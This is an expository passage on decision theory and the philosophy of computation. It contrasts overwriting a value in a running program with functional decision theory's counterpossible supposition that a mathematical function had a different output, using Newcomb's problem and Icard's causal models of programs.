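# Overwriting a Computation's Output and Supposing That a Mathematical Function Had a Different Value

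## Programs, physical runs and mathematical functions

A calculator that adds 6288 and 1048 shows 7336. Someone who tampers with the circuit can make it display 7337, but the sum will still be 7336. Two groups of researchers ask what would have happened "had this computation returned something else", and they mean different things by it. Computer scientists who study the inner workings of programs and neural networks change a value inside a running machine and trace what follows. Some decision theorists (people who study how an agent ought to choose) want the agent to suppose that the mathematical function behind her choice had a different value, which is impossible if read literally. It is an open question whether knowing what follows from changing a value in a machine can support claims about what would follow if a mathematical function had a different value.

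### The sum, the procedure and the machine

Addition is a *mathematical function*, a fixed pairing of inputs with outputs. It pairs (6288, 1048) with 7336 and (3, 4) with 7. In his 1982 book *Vision*, the vision scientist David Marr used a supermarket cash register to explain that the properties of addition hold however people write the numbers and carry out the sum. For example, the order of the two numbers makes no difference and adding zero has no effect, whether the numbers are in Roman numerals or binary. A function doesn't happen at a particular time or place, and it has no parts that could break.

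A *program* is a procedure for getting from the inputs to the output. The one children learn for addition starts with the rightmost digits and carries. For 6288 and 1048, 8 and 8 make 16, so it writes 6 and carries 1; 8, 4 and the carried 1 make 13, so it writes 3 and carries 1; 2, 0 and the carried 1 make 3; and 6 and 1 make 7. Another program might convert both numbers to binary, add them and convert the result back. Both programs compute the same function but produce different intermediate values.

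A *physical instance* is one machine carrying out one run, such as this calculator on this desk at ten past three. Very different objects can run the same procedure. Marr observed that a child with a pencil may follow the same steps as the transistors in a cash register, and he also mentioned a tic-tac-toe machine that two programmers had built out of Tinkertoys, a children's construction set. Computer scientists often distinguish more levels than this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* lists six, from the customer's intention down to the physical execution, and separates an algorithm from the source code that expresses it. Three levels are enough to discuss what an event can change.

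Events can change a run, or which program a machine runs, as when an engineer installs new code, but they cannot change addition. If a cosmic ray strikes a calculator's circuit while it is adding 6288 and 1048, and the display reads 7337, the display is wrong because the sum is still 7336. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) use this accident to explain why someone who sees one calculator return 7336 can be fairly sure, but not certain, that a second calculator on the other side of the world will return the same answer, although no signal passes between them. The only reason for doubt is that one of them might malfunction, which would not affect the other.

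It isn't obvious what ties a run to a function. If a thing computes whenever some mapping matches its successive states to the steps of a computation, then a rock warming in the morning sun computes. If we label its temperature at four successive moments 0, 1, 0, 1, the rock has gone through the same sequence as a NOT gate (a circuit that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0) whose output feeds back into its input. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* describes several ways to exclude the rock. One is to require that the mapping also hold for what *would* have happened in other circumstances. The rock fails that test, since at dusk the same temperature might have been followed by a fall instead of a rise. The calculator passes, because it would have shown 7337 if someone had typed 1049 instead of 1048.

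On accounts of this kind, calling the calculator an adding machine therefore involves claims about runs that never took place. These claims concern other *inputs*, and they are consistent with arithmetic. The function pairs (6288, 1049) with 7337, so we can suppose that the calculator received those inputs and returned 7337 without supposing that addition is any different. The problem arises when we suppose that the function had a different value for the same input.

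### Causal models and interventions

Causal models give a precise form to claims about what a machine would have done. A *causal model* is a set of variables, each with an *equation* that fixes its value from other variables. For example, a model of a calculator on which the first number is always 6288 can have three variables: K for the second number typed, R for the content of the result register (the memory cell that holds the answer), and D for the number on the display.

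- K = 1048
- R = 6288 + K
- D = R

The variables on the right-hand side of an equation are the *parents* of the variable on the left. K is the parent of R, and R is the parent of D. K has no parent in the model; a person enters its value from outside. We run the model by starting with the variables that have no parents and working forward. Here K is 1048, so R is 7336, and therefore D is 7336.

An *intervention*, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x and recomputes whatever depends on X. Under do(R = 7337), the second line becomes R = 7337. D also changes to 7337, because its equation still copies the register, but K stays at 1048. The intervention cuts R off from its parent and leaves every other equation unchanged, so it affects the display but not the keys. The corresponding physical act is an *overwrite*, which puts 7337 into the register during the run.

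The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains that observing a value differs from setting it, because an observed value arose in the normal way and therefore carries information about its causes. If a technician finds 7337 in the register of a working calculator of this design, she can conclude that someone typed 1049. She can't conclude this if she put the 7337 there herself. In symbols, the probability of K = 1049 given that R = 7337 is 1, but given do(R = 7337) it is the same as it was before she intervened.

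None of the three variables stands for the sum of 6288 and 1048. The equation for R *uses* addition, and do(R = 7337) stops the register from getting its value by addition, but the intervention does not change addition itself. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) make a related distinction in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They accept Turing machines, Python programs and neural networks as causal models, since each has parts that one can treat as variables and hold at chosen values. They exclude the theory of recursive functions, a purely mathematical way of characterising which functions are computable, because in their view it does not describe a computation in the relevant sense.

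A modeller could add a fourth variable, label it "the value of 6288 + 1048", and draw an arrow from it to the register. The notation would then allow do(sum = 7337), but much of the dispute is about whether that expression would describe anything.

### Counterfactuals and counterpossibles

A *counterfactual* is a conditional about what would have happened in some circumstance, usually one that did not arise, such as "if the register had held 7337, the display would have shown 7337". To evaluate a counterfactual in a causal model, we intervene to make the antecedent (the if-part) true, then check whether the then-part holds. In this example it does, so the counterfactual is true. "If the register had held 7337, someone would have typed 1049" is false, because the intervention does not change K.

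A *counterpossible* is a conditional whose antecedent could not have been true, such as "if 6288 + 1048 were 7337, this calculator would show 7337". It has the same grammar as the counterfactual about the register, and many people will feel it is true in much the same way. But no overwrite can make its antecedent true, so there is no altered run to inspect.

In the logic that the Stanford Encyclopedia sets out, a conditional whose antecedent gives one variable two values at once (the register holds 7336 and also holds 7337) is trivially true, whatever its consequent. This rule could be extended to counterpossibles, but then "if 6288 + 1048 were 7337, the display would go blank" would be true, and so would any other conditional with the same antecedent. That may be tolerable in a logic textbook, but it is useless to someone who wants to compare two options, at least one of which is impossible,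 by asking what each would lead to.

### Two problems about copies and predictions

A small family of puzzles led decision theorists to this position. In one of them, the psychological twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent and her twin sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate, and each must cooperate or defect. They know that they reason in the same way, from the same considerations. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

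Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, replaces the twin with a predictor. The agent faces a transparent box A, which contains $1,000, and an opaque box B, which contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only box B. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares give, a predictor whose past forecasts were right 99% of the time has put the million in box B if she expected the agent to take that box alone, and has otherwise left it empty. She settled the matter and went away before the agent came to choose. The agent's possible winnings are the same four sums as in the dilemma:

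| The agent's choice | Twin cooperates, or box B is full | Twin defects, or box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, or take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Defect, or take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The bottom row pays $1,000 more in either column, but agents who reason their way to the bottom row will mostly be in the right-hand column.

The two standard theories of rational choice differ in how an agent evaluates her act. An agent who follows *causal decision theory* (CDT) treats her act as an intervention and asks what it would bring about, holding fixed everything it does not cause. Under *evidential decision theory* (EDT), she treats it as an observation and asks how good the news that she had performed it would be.

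In Newcomb's problem, the EDT agent calculates that taking only box B is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and that taking both boxes is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000, so she takes only box B. The CDT agent reasons that her choice cannot change what is already in box B, so taking both boxes gets her an extra $1,000 whatever the chance that box B is full. She takes both, but the predictor has usually foreseen this and left box B empty, so she usually leaves with $1,000. For the same reasons, two EDT agents in the twin dilemma cooperate and get $1,000,000 each, while two CDT agents defect and get $1,000 each. Defenders of CDT reply that such problems merely reward irrationality.

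Although EDT gets the million, people have looked for a third theory, even one that involves impossible suppositions, because treating one's own act as an observation goes badly wrong in other cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Cheryl, who has a potassium deficiency on 20% of days. The deficiency gives her a 90% chance of eating a banana and a 90% chance of a migraine; without it, each chance is 10%. Bananas don't cause the migraines, but learning that she has eaten one raises the probability of a migraine to about 0.65, compared with about 0.12 if she hasn't. *Making* her eat one leaves the probability at 0.26, and so does making her abstain. Cheryl enjoys bananas and dreads migraines, so if she follows the simplest form of EDT, she skips the banana, even though this does nothing to prevent a migraine.

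Yudkowsky and Soares want an agent who collects the million and also eats the banana. The deficiency is only correlated with Cheryl's breakfast, whereas the twin in the other room is making the same decision as the agent, much as two calculators compute the same sum. Their proposal, *functional decision theory* (FDT), therefore has the agent suppose that the function she and her twin both compute has a different output. They accept that this supposition is counterpossible, because a function that in fact returns "cooperate" can no more return "defect" than 6288 and 1048 can add up to something other than 7336. They consider FDT's main drawback relative to CDT to be that there is no satisfactory account of how to reason from such suppositions.

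Causal abstraction is a worked-out theory of when a coarse causal description of a physical system is correct, both in the run that took place and under interventions. One such description is "the register holds 7337", which summarises a great many voltages. With this theory, researchers can say with some rigour what would have followed if a particular machine had returned something else. Does the theory also support claims about the function that the machine computes?

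## Which change of output a logical decision theory asks about

"If the agent's decision procedure had returned *take both boxes*" can describe two different changes. In the first, her body acts differently, and she takes two boxes instead of one. In the second, her decision function gives a different answer for her situation wherever anyone computes it, including in the predictor's head. An overwrite could bring about the first change but not the second. CDT uses the first change and FDT uses the second, so anyone judging a claim of this form should start by saying which variable changes.

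### The two formulas

In both theories, the agent pictures how the world would look if she took each option, works out the value she could expect in that world, and takes the option with the highest expected value. Yudkowsky and Soares compare these pictures to notes on scratch paper, since she need not believe them or think that they describe worlds that exist somewhere. The two theories differ in how she should construct the pictures.

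A CDT agent has a probability distribution P over the variables that matter to her, a graph G with an arrow from each variable to those that directly depend on it, and an observation x. If V is the value of the outcome and E stands for expected value, she chooses the act a that maximises

E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x).

An FDT agent chooses the a that maximises

E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)).

Act is a physical variable that describes how her body moves, while FDT(P, G, x) is a variable for a mathematical fact, what the FDT procedure returns given this model and this observation. Her model also has variables for the outputs of other functions, such as one for 6288 + 1048, which should have most of its probability on 7336. The model can contain a variable for the output of the procedure that is using it, because the agent can name the variable without knowing its value, and the logician Stephen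 Kleene showed in 1938 how to construct programs that contain accurate descriptions of themselves.

Yudkowsky and Soares also describe the difference in terms of types and tokens, a distinction they take from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. The word "banana" contains three tokens of one type, the letter *a*. They write that a CDT agent intervenes on the token "my action is a", while an FDT agent intervenes on the type. In the twin dilemma, the agent's cooperation and her twin's are two tokens, and an FDT agent supposes a change in the type they share. The comparison also shows why this is odd, since I can erase one *a* on a page and leave the others, but I can't do anything to the letter itself.

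Their reply to the complaint that nobody can control a type is that CDT has the same trouble with tokens. A deterministic agent can really perform only one act, and yet CDT has her imagine performing others. That is a fair point about what *will* happen, since neither agent's rejected alternative ever comes about. It is less convincing about what *could* happen. A cosmic ray could make a deterministic agent's hands close on both boxes, but no event could make her decision function return a different answer to the same input. (Yudkowsky and Soares also accuse CDT of using impossible interventions of its own, which is a separate charge.)

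### Newcomb's problem with each variable

In a CDT agent's graph for Newcomb's problem, her predisposition has arrows to her act and to the prediction. The prediction has an arrow to the contents of box B, and the payoff depends on those contents and on her act. When she sets Act, she cuts its arrow from the predisposition and leaves the prediction alone. If p is the chance that box B is full, then taking only box B is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth

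p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

Two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead whether p is 0.01 or 0.99.

An FDT agent's graph has the output of her decision function where the CDT agent's graph has the predisposition. If she sets this output to "one box", her act will match it, and the prediction will match it with 99% reliability, so Box B is full with probability 0.99. If she sets it to "both boxes", that probability is 0.01. These are the probabilities the EDT agent used, so one-boxing is again worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000.

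| Variable the agent sets | Chance that box B is full | Value of taking only box B | Value of taking both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her act | p, whatever she does | p × $1,000,000 | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |
| Her decision function's output | 0.99 for one box, 0.01 for both | $990,000 | $11,000 |

The EDT agent gets the figures in the bottom row by conditioning on her act, which keeps every correlation between the act and the rest of the world. An FDT agent keeps only the correlations for which her graph has an arrow. Cheryl's graph has no arrow from the output of her decision function to her potassium level, so she eats the banana if she follows FDT.

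FDT's extra arrows represent *subjunctive dependence*. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviours subjunctively depend on that function. This holds even for systems with no shared history, such as two calculators on opposite sides of the universe, built by species that discovered arithmetic independently. Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris copies down whatever a calculator displays, what she writes depends on the display both causally and subjunctively. But if that calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colours don't depend on each other in either way, because the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the scribe had bought a green one.

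Observations get different treatment as well. A CDT agent conditions on what she sees. An FDT agent changes *which variable she sets*, because "my output on seeing a full box" and "my output on seeing an empty box" are two different variables. This has a startling consequence if box B is transparent and the predictor fills it only if she expects the agent to leave box A behind on seeing box B full. Suppose the agent looks and sees the million. A CDT agent compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and takes both boxes. An FDT agent who would take both boxes if she saw box B empty calculates as follows:

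- If her output on seeing a full box is "one box", she gets $1,000,000 with probability 0.99 and $1,000 with probability 0.01, which is worth $990,010.
- If it is "both boxes", she gets $1,001,000 with probability 0.01 and $1,000 with probability 0.99, which is worth $11,000.

So she leaves the $1,000 behind. She can see that the box is full, but she has considered a supposition under which it is probably empty.

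### How a variable for ignorance became a variable to set

The extra variable originally had a more modest purpose. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) imagines two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, about to multiply 678 by 987 at the same moment, so that no signal can pass between them. You have inspected both down to the transistors and found no faults, but you haven't done the multiplication. Someone trustworthy tells you the answer is either 669186 or 669168. You might reasonably give each number a 50% chance of appearing on each screen.

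An ordinary causal graph gives the wrong probabilities for what the two screens show together. It may show a common cause, such as the factory that made both calculators, but you have already examined everything the factory could have contributed. The Markov condition, a rule that causal graphs obey, then requires any remaining uncertainty about the two calculators to be independent. That would imply a 25% chance that the Mongolian screen shows 669186 while the Neptunian one shows 669168. A ticket that paid $100 in that event would be worth $25, but Yudkowsky observes that you wouldn't pay ten cents for it.

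To fix this, he adds a variable for the product itself, with an arrow to each screen. He calls it the "Platonic output" but says he is making no claim about Platonic objects. On his account, the variable represents our ignorance of the product, which behaves in some ways as if the product were a cause. Someone who knew every logical consequence of her beliefs would never be unsure of a product, so she would not need the variable.

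If I see 669186 on the Mongolian screen, I can infer what the Neptunian screen shows. The new variable accounts for this inference, which is ordinary learning and doesn't yet involve supposing that the product is different. Yudkowsky goes further and *sets* the variable when he turns to Newcomb's problem. He imagines Andy, a person whose mind runs on a computer. Experimenters copy Andy at seven in the morning, run the copy through the choice, and fill box B only if the copy takes that box alone. Andy himself chooses at eight. A single variable, for the output of Andy's decision computation, has arrows to both the copy's choice and Andy's own. Yudkowsky applies the standard method for counterfactuals to this variable. If the output were "only box B", the copy would choose that, the box would hold the million, and Andy would also take only box B. If it were "both", the box would be empty.

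LessWrong Wiki's *Timeless decision theory* sums up the resulting rule by saying that agents should decide as if they were determining the output of the abstract computation that they implement. Yudkowsky's post *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* opens by quoting Wei Dai, who had proposed a related theory, asking why Yudkowsky hadn't mentioned earlier that his theory mainly had to do with logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things one already believes. Dai's description fits the calculators well, but Andy's case also requires someone to reason from an output that the computation doesn't have. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, call this second ingredient "logical counterfactuals" and treat it as a promising path for future research. Two years later, Yudkowsky and Soares published a formula for FDT without having completed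 that research.

Levinstein and Soares (2020) then made the case to philosophers in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, with the slogan "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." In the title problem, Death tells you in Damascus that he is coming for you tomorrow. Yesterday he perfectly predicted which city you would be in, and he must go there. You value your life at $1,000, and you can stay for nothing or flee to Aleppo for $1. If you set only your act, Death's destination stays fixed, so whichever city you are sure you will choose, the other looks better. If you set your decision function's output instead, Death's destination changes with yours. You die either way, so staying is better because it saves $1.

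A variant from the philosopher Arif Ahmed shows CDT's disadvantage more clearly. Fleeing is now free, but for $1 you can buy a truly random coin that Death cannot predict. Without the coin you will certainly die, and with it you have an even chance of surviving. Under CDT, at least one of the two cities always offers at least a 50% chance of survival, worth at least $500, while the coin is worth $499 after its price, so the agent declines it. Under FDT, each city is worth nothing without the coin, so the agent buys it.

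I find it hard to side with CDT here, but the case supports a weaker conclusion than Levinstein and Soares want. It shows that when you deliberate, you should treat Death's destination as varying with your choice. EDT also treats it that way, as Levinstein and Soares acknowledge, without supposing anything about a function.

In another of Levinstein and Soares's cases, you have a chance to shoot a despot. One person in five has a brain lesion that steadies the nerves but makes the hands shake, so people who have it are more likely to shoot and always miss. A hit is worth 10 and a miss is worth −30. Levinstein and Soares argue that no causal arrow can run from the lesion to FDT's output, because that output, given its inputs, is a fixed mathematical fact. The lesion can, however, influence which algorithm controls the body. In their version, some fraction y of people shoot or hold back on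 a hard-wired impulse, whatever FDT recommends. The recommendation matters only for the rest, and for them shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2 on average. Recommending it therefore adds 2 × (1 − y), so FDT favours shooting.

So the variable for FDT's output has no physical parents. The calculator's result register had one, the number typed, and do(R = 7337) cut the link between them. An agent who sets her decision function's output cuts no physical link and overrides only the mathematics that gives the function its value.

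### What the formula takes as given

Yudkowsky and Soares would have preferred not to borrow the do operator from causal models. They first write FDT with an operator called *true*, which takes a logical sentence and updates P to represent a scenario in which the sentence holds. The agent would maximise

E(V | true(FDT(P, x) = a)).

The operator would be general enough to ask how likely the Riemann hypothesis (a conjecture that bears on how the primes are distributed) would be if the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, were false. But they concede that it isn't clear how to define such an operator. They instead require that the agent already have a graph G showing how a change in a logical variable would affect everything else. The do operator can then be applied to G.

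*True* was supposed to determine what else would be different if the function had another output, but now somebody has to know that before drawing the graph. CDT also takes its graph as an input, but the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed the do operator, has given an account of how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment. An engineer who doubts the arrow from the register to the display can overwrite the register and watch the display, but nobody can vary the value of 6288 + 1048. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the lack of a comparable method for subjunctive dependence as perhaps the largest open problem for FDT, and they aren't sure that Pearl's framework can accommodate one.

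Drawing the arrows is easiest when the predictor runs an exact copy of the agent. Most predictors would take shortcuts, as Gauss is said to have done at school when adding the numbers from 1 to 100. If the shortcut provably gives the same answer as the agent's own computation, one variable can still represent both. For a predictor who is merely reliable, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from the agent's computation to the prediction, because if we changed the agent's computation, say by replacing one of its parameters, the predictor would change her simulation, whereas changing her simulation would not affect the agent.

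He calls this reasoning somewhat ad hoc, and I think it has a more specific fault. An engineer could replace a parameter, but Andy would then be running a different computation. The argument therefore supports an arrow to the predictor's expectation from the choice of which computation Andy runs, but it doesn't show what depends on the value of the computation he is already running.

High accuracy doesn't guarantee an arrow either. Suppose that 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes, the agent has blue eyes, and the predictor looks only at eye colour. Levinstein and Soares point out that the prediction then doesn't depend on the agent's algorithm, so an FDT agent takes both boxes. They accept that FDT needs a general account of when a prediction depends on an algorithm, a notion of similarity for algorithms that are close but not identical, and a theory of what would follow if a logical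 truth were false. They have none of these, though they think it is clear enough what an FDT agent should suppose in each of their examples. I agree that it is clear for exact copies, because if we suppose a different output at all, we should suppose it for every copy.

### The appeal to unproved mathematics

Yudkowsky and Soares regard this difficulty as "technical rather than philosophical". They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An FDT agent also has a narrower task than a mathematician, because she only needs to answer questions such as how a predictor's forecast would differ if her algorithm had a different output. People seem to answer such questions fairly well.

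But being unsure whether a statement is true is different from supposing that a statement you know to be true is false. In the calculator example, before you multiply 678 by 987, you can suppose that the answer is 669168 and conclude that both screens will show 669168. You are conditioning on a statement you gave a probability of one half. Then you do the multiplication and get 669186. If you are now certain of that answer, 669168 has probability zero, and the usual formula for a conditional probability requires dividing by zero. So conditioning, which worked before you knew the answer, doesn't tell you how to suppose a different answer afterwards.

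In 2010 Yudkowsky drew this distinction using Fermat's last theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. He wrote that we can reason coherently about a world in which the theorem is false as long as we don't know it is true. Once we have proved it, supposing it false leads to visibly inconsistent mathematics, from which one can derive anything. He concluded that a decision maker should never picture a world that contains a logical inconsistency she can see. In 2017, more than twenty years after the theorem was proved, he and Soares used it to make the opposite point. They wrote that if FDT had a different output, other things about the universe would be different, much as elliptic curves would have different properties if Fermat's last theorem were false.

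A defender of FDT could reply that an agent who is still deliberating is like a mathematician who hasn't yet found the proof. She hasn't finished computing her decision function, so as far as she knows, it could output any of her options. That seems right for an agent who has no idea what she will decide. But Yudkowsky and Soares expect an agent who understands FDT to be almost certain, before she finishes the computation, that she will take one box, and they need her to still be able to compare her options. They object to EDT partly because an agent who is certain she will take a $1 bill can't even consider taking a $100 bill instead, since she can't condition on an act she is certain she won't perform. If FDT's suppositions were only a way of handling ignorance, its agents would have the same problem.

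The do operator keeps them from getting stuck, since it can set a variable to a value that has probability zero. Even if I am certain that the register holds 7336, I can work out what the display would show under do(R = 7337). I trust the result because I know how the display gets its number from the register, and I could check it. An FDT agent's graph also gives her a figure for two-boxing, $11,000, however sure she is that she won't do it. But that figure is only as reliable as the arrow from her function's output to the prediction, and she has no comparable way to check that arrow at a value the function doesn't take.

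Mathematicians sometimes suppose things they know to be false, as when they prove to a class that there is no largest prime by supposing that there is one. They are trying to reach a contradiction, and the proof ends when they do. An agent who compares two boxes needs a rule about where to stop, because she has to draw some consequences from her supposition without going as far as the contradiction.

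People readily say things like "if I had decided to take both boxes, she would have seen it coming." This is some evidence that they have a workable way of thinking about predictors, but weaker evidence that they are supposing a different value for a mathematical function. They may instead be imagining that they had been greedier or had reasoned differently that morning, either of which could have happened.

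## How to overwrite a value in a running program and trace the result

A debugger lets a programmer pause a running program, change a value in its memory and resume the run to see what the program would have done with that value. In *Causes and Effects in Computer Programs*, Zeller compares programmers with historians. To learn whether the "butterfly" ballot in West Palm Beach made George W. Bush president, a historian would have to repeat the election without it, whereas a programmer can repeat a run as often as she likes, change one thing and see whether the outcome changes.

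### A calculator that checks its own sum

Machine A adds 6288 and 1048 and stores the result in a register, R. As a check, it then subtracts 1048 from the value in R. If the answer is 6288, a green light comes on; otherwise, a red one does. When either light comes on, a scribe beside the machine copies down the value in R. Machine B, far away, adds the same two numbers and displays the result.

An engineer pauses A just after the addition, replaces the 7336 in R with 7337 and lets the machine carry on.

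| What happens | Ordinary run | Run with the overwrite |
|---|---|---|
| A adds 6288 and 1048 | R = 7336 | R = 7336 |
| The engineer acts | (nothing) | R = 7337 |
| A subtracts 1048 from R | 6288 | 6289 |
| A compares the answer with 6288 | green light | red light |
| The scribe copies R | 7336 | 7337 |
| B displays its own result | 7336 | 7336 |

The engineer chose only one number in the right-hand column, 7337. The entries below it result from rules that the machines and the scribe were already following. For example, 6289 is 7337 − 1048 by ordinary subtraction. The engineer supposed only that a register held 7337. If she had supposed that the *sum* was 7337, it would be much less clear whether the check should pass.

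The overwrite therefore has a definite result. "R holds 7337" and "6288 + 1048 = 7336" are both true in the altered run, so no contradiction will appear however long the engineer lets it continue. Unlike an FDT agent, she doesn't need a rule about where to stop drawing consequences.

### Programs as causal models

The self-checking calculator is easy to write as a causal model, with C for the answer to the subtraction, L for the light, S for the scribe's copy and D for B's display:

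- R = 6288 + 1048
- C = R − 1048
- L = green if C = 6288, otherwise red
- S = R
- D = 6288 + 1048

The engineer's act is do(R = 7337). D doesn't change, because its equation doesn't mention R.

Most programs are harder to write this way because they reuse memory cells. A program that counts to ten may contain the instruction X := X + 1, which replaces the number in X with the next one. If we read that instruction as an equation, it has no solution.

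Icard, in *From Programs to Causal Models*, therefore defines interventions on the program itself. His programs are Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on a tape, and his variables are stretches of the tape. An intervention turns a program into a new one that begins by writing the chosen values to the chosen variables. The new program then follows the old program's instructions, but before each one it checks whether the current cell belongs to a chosen variable. If so, it carries out the instruction without changing the cell's contents. The variable keeps its value throughout the run, whatever the old program would have written there.

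We can also use such interventions to test whether one variable directly affects another. We vary the first, hold everything else except the second fixed, and see whether the second changes. If we hold C at 6288, the light is green whether R is 7336 or 7337, so R has no direct effect on the light. If we hold R fixed and change C from 6288 to 6289, the light changes. Icard proves that no procedure can determine for every program whether one variable directly affects another. A search through all the pairs of interventions will eventually find a direct effect if there is one, but it may go on forever if there isn't.

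Holding a variable from the start of a run can have odd consequences. In one of Icard's examples, Alf has two neighbours, Bea and Cam, and each will help him if he is in trouble unless the other is already on the way. The program has four lines, and at first nobody is going anywhere:

1. If Alf is in trouble and Cam is not going, Bea decides to go.
2. If Alf is in trouble and Bea is not going, Cam decides to go.
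3. Bea goes if she has decided to.
4. Cam goes if Cam has decided to.

If we hold "Alf is in trouble" true, both neighbours look, see nobody and set off. If we also hold "Bea is going" true, Cam stays at home, because Bea is already going when the program reaches line 2. So it seems right that if Alf were in trouble, both would go, and that if Alf were in trouble and Bea were going, Cam wouldn't go. No causal model made of equations allows both claims, because in such a model, setting a variable to the value it would have had anyway changes nothing else.

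The puzzle depends on an ambiguity about time. In the first claim Bea is going by the end of the run, and in the second from the beginning. The puzzle disappears if we use separate variables for what she is doing at each stage. Ibeling and Icard (2018), in *On the Conditional Logic of Simulation Models*, accept this but think it too strict to require everyone to specify times, partly because people often use programs whose inner workings they don't understand. That is reasonable for everyday conditionals. But an engineer who overwrites a value has to pick a moment to pause the machine, so there is little reason to leave the time out.

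In *On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning*, Ibeling and Icard (2019) prove that for every program meeting certain conditions, there is a set of computable equations that supports exactly the same counterfactuals, and vice versa. The program must write to each variable at most once, and each variable must have a place in time and influence only later ones. Every variable must also get a value under any intervention a computer could carry out, and holding a variable at the value it would have had anyway must make no difference. A register that a program rewrites a hundred times can meet the first condition if we treat it as a hundred variables. The engineer's overwrite is then an ordinary intervention on one of them, which we can call R₁, the number in R when A starts its first subtraction.

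The overwrite therefore changes nothing that happened before it. The inputs are still 6288 and 1048, and A's circuit still produced 7336 when it added them. If somebody had done the sum on Monday to predict what A would store on Tuesday, her written prediction would still be 7336 after Tuesday's overwrite. FDT's supposition is meant to change the predictor's forecast, so it can't be an intervention on a variable in the agent's own run.

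If a program uses random numbers, we also need to reuse the ones from the original run. Icard describes a race in which a tortoise starts one step ahead of a hare and moves one step per turn. On each turn the hare has a one-in-four chance of jumping, by one to seven steps. Suppose the hare jumps one step on the first turn, rests on the second, and jumps three on the third, which brings it level with the tortoise at step 4. To find out whether it would have caught up by then without the first jump, we keep the random numbers from the actual race and change only the hare's position after the first turn, from 1 to 0. The hare then reaches step 3 and is still behind. The fourth turn has no recorded numbers, so we can only calculate the hare's chance of catching up. The tortoise will be at step 5, so the hare must jump at least two steps, which has a probability of 1/4 × 6/7 = 3/14.

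Icard's framework has no separate category for causal dependence, so it treats "If the vase had dropped, it would have broken" and "if the vase had been turquoise, it would have been blue" the same way. He considers this an advantage for a theory of how people think and talk, because it isn't obvious that the mind treats causal and logical dependence differently. A defender of FDT might hope to use the same method for the sum, but a simulation with a cell for the sum would have the same drawback as FDT's graph, because the programmer would have to decide what depends on that cell before she could write the simulation.

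### A single overwrite and a held value

The engineer overwrites R only once, and A can write to R again later. Icard's interventions, by contrast, hold a value fixed for the whole run. This difference doesn't affect the check, the light or the scribe in the calculator described so far, because A writes to R only once. It does affect them if we rewire the machine so that a red light makes it add again until the light is green.

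| | Single overwrite | Held value |
|---|---|---|
| First check | R = 7337, answer 6289, red | R = 7337, answer 6289, red |
| Second check | R = 7336, answer 6288, green | R = 7337, answer 6289, red |
| Third check | none, because A has stopped | R = 7337, answer 6289, red |

After a single overwrite, the machine adds again and stores 7336, which corrects the register and turns the light green. If the scribe copied R at the first red light, she still has 7337 in her notebook. If you hold the value instead, A's circuit keeps producing 7336, but the register never stores it, so the light stays red.

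The claim "if R had held 7337, the light would have ended up green" is therefore true if we overwrite R once, but false if we hold it at 7337. In the notation for interventions, the single overwrite is do(R₁ = 7337), and the held value is the infinite list do(R₁ = 7337, R₂ = 7337, …). Ibeling and Icard's 2019 framework can handle this list because they designed it for infinitely many variables. They also let a variable be "undefined", which suits R₂ in the ordinary run, where A never adds a second time.

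The endless run also exposes a difficulty in the logic of their 2018 paper, where [α]β means roughly "if α were held true, β would be true". More precisely, [α]β is true exactly when β is true at the end of every run that halts with α held. Some familiar rules still hold. For instance, [α]α is always true, and [α]β and [α](β → γ) together imply [α]γ. The rule that fails for Alf's neighbours also fails here. But when we hold R at 7337, A never halts, so there is no finished run to make either "the light would be red" or "the light would be green" false. Both are therefore true under this definition.

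The conditionals here are trivially true because the run has no final state, whereas the earlier ones were trivially true because their antecedents were impossible. Someone could hold the register at 7337 and watch the red light for as long as she liked, but there would never be a final state to inspect. We can avoid this problem by asking about a stage of the run instead, since the light is red at every check. We can also consider only programs that always halt, for which Ibeling and Icard add an axiom that rules out these trivial truths. They also prove that no general method can tell, for every program, whether it would halt with a given result under a given intervention. For a machine as simple as A, we can tell by inspection.

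Holding a cell at a value can change what a program does even when the value is correct. Ibeling and Icard describe how a program can detect that someone is holding a cell. The program flips the cell's value, reads it back to see whether it changed, and then restores it. Suppose A ran this test on R and sounded an alarm if the value didn't change. The alarm would sound if the engineer held R at 7336, but not if she overwrote 7336 with 7336 once. Returning a value is one event in a run, whereas holding a value also prevents any later step from correcting it. A single overwrite is therefore usually the better model of "had this computation returned something else".

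### How Zeller traced a compiler crash

Programmers can use single overwrites to find out why a program fails. In *Isolating Cause-Effect Chains from Computer Programs*, Zeller (2002) tried this on GCC, a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions). Version 2.95.2 crashed when compiling a short program with optimisation switched on. When Zeller deleted "+ 1.0" from one line of that program, GCC compiled it without trouble. He wanted to know how those few characters led to the crash, but the code that handled such additions was scattered throughout GCC.

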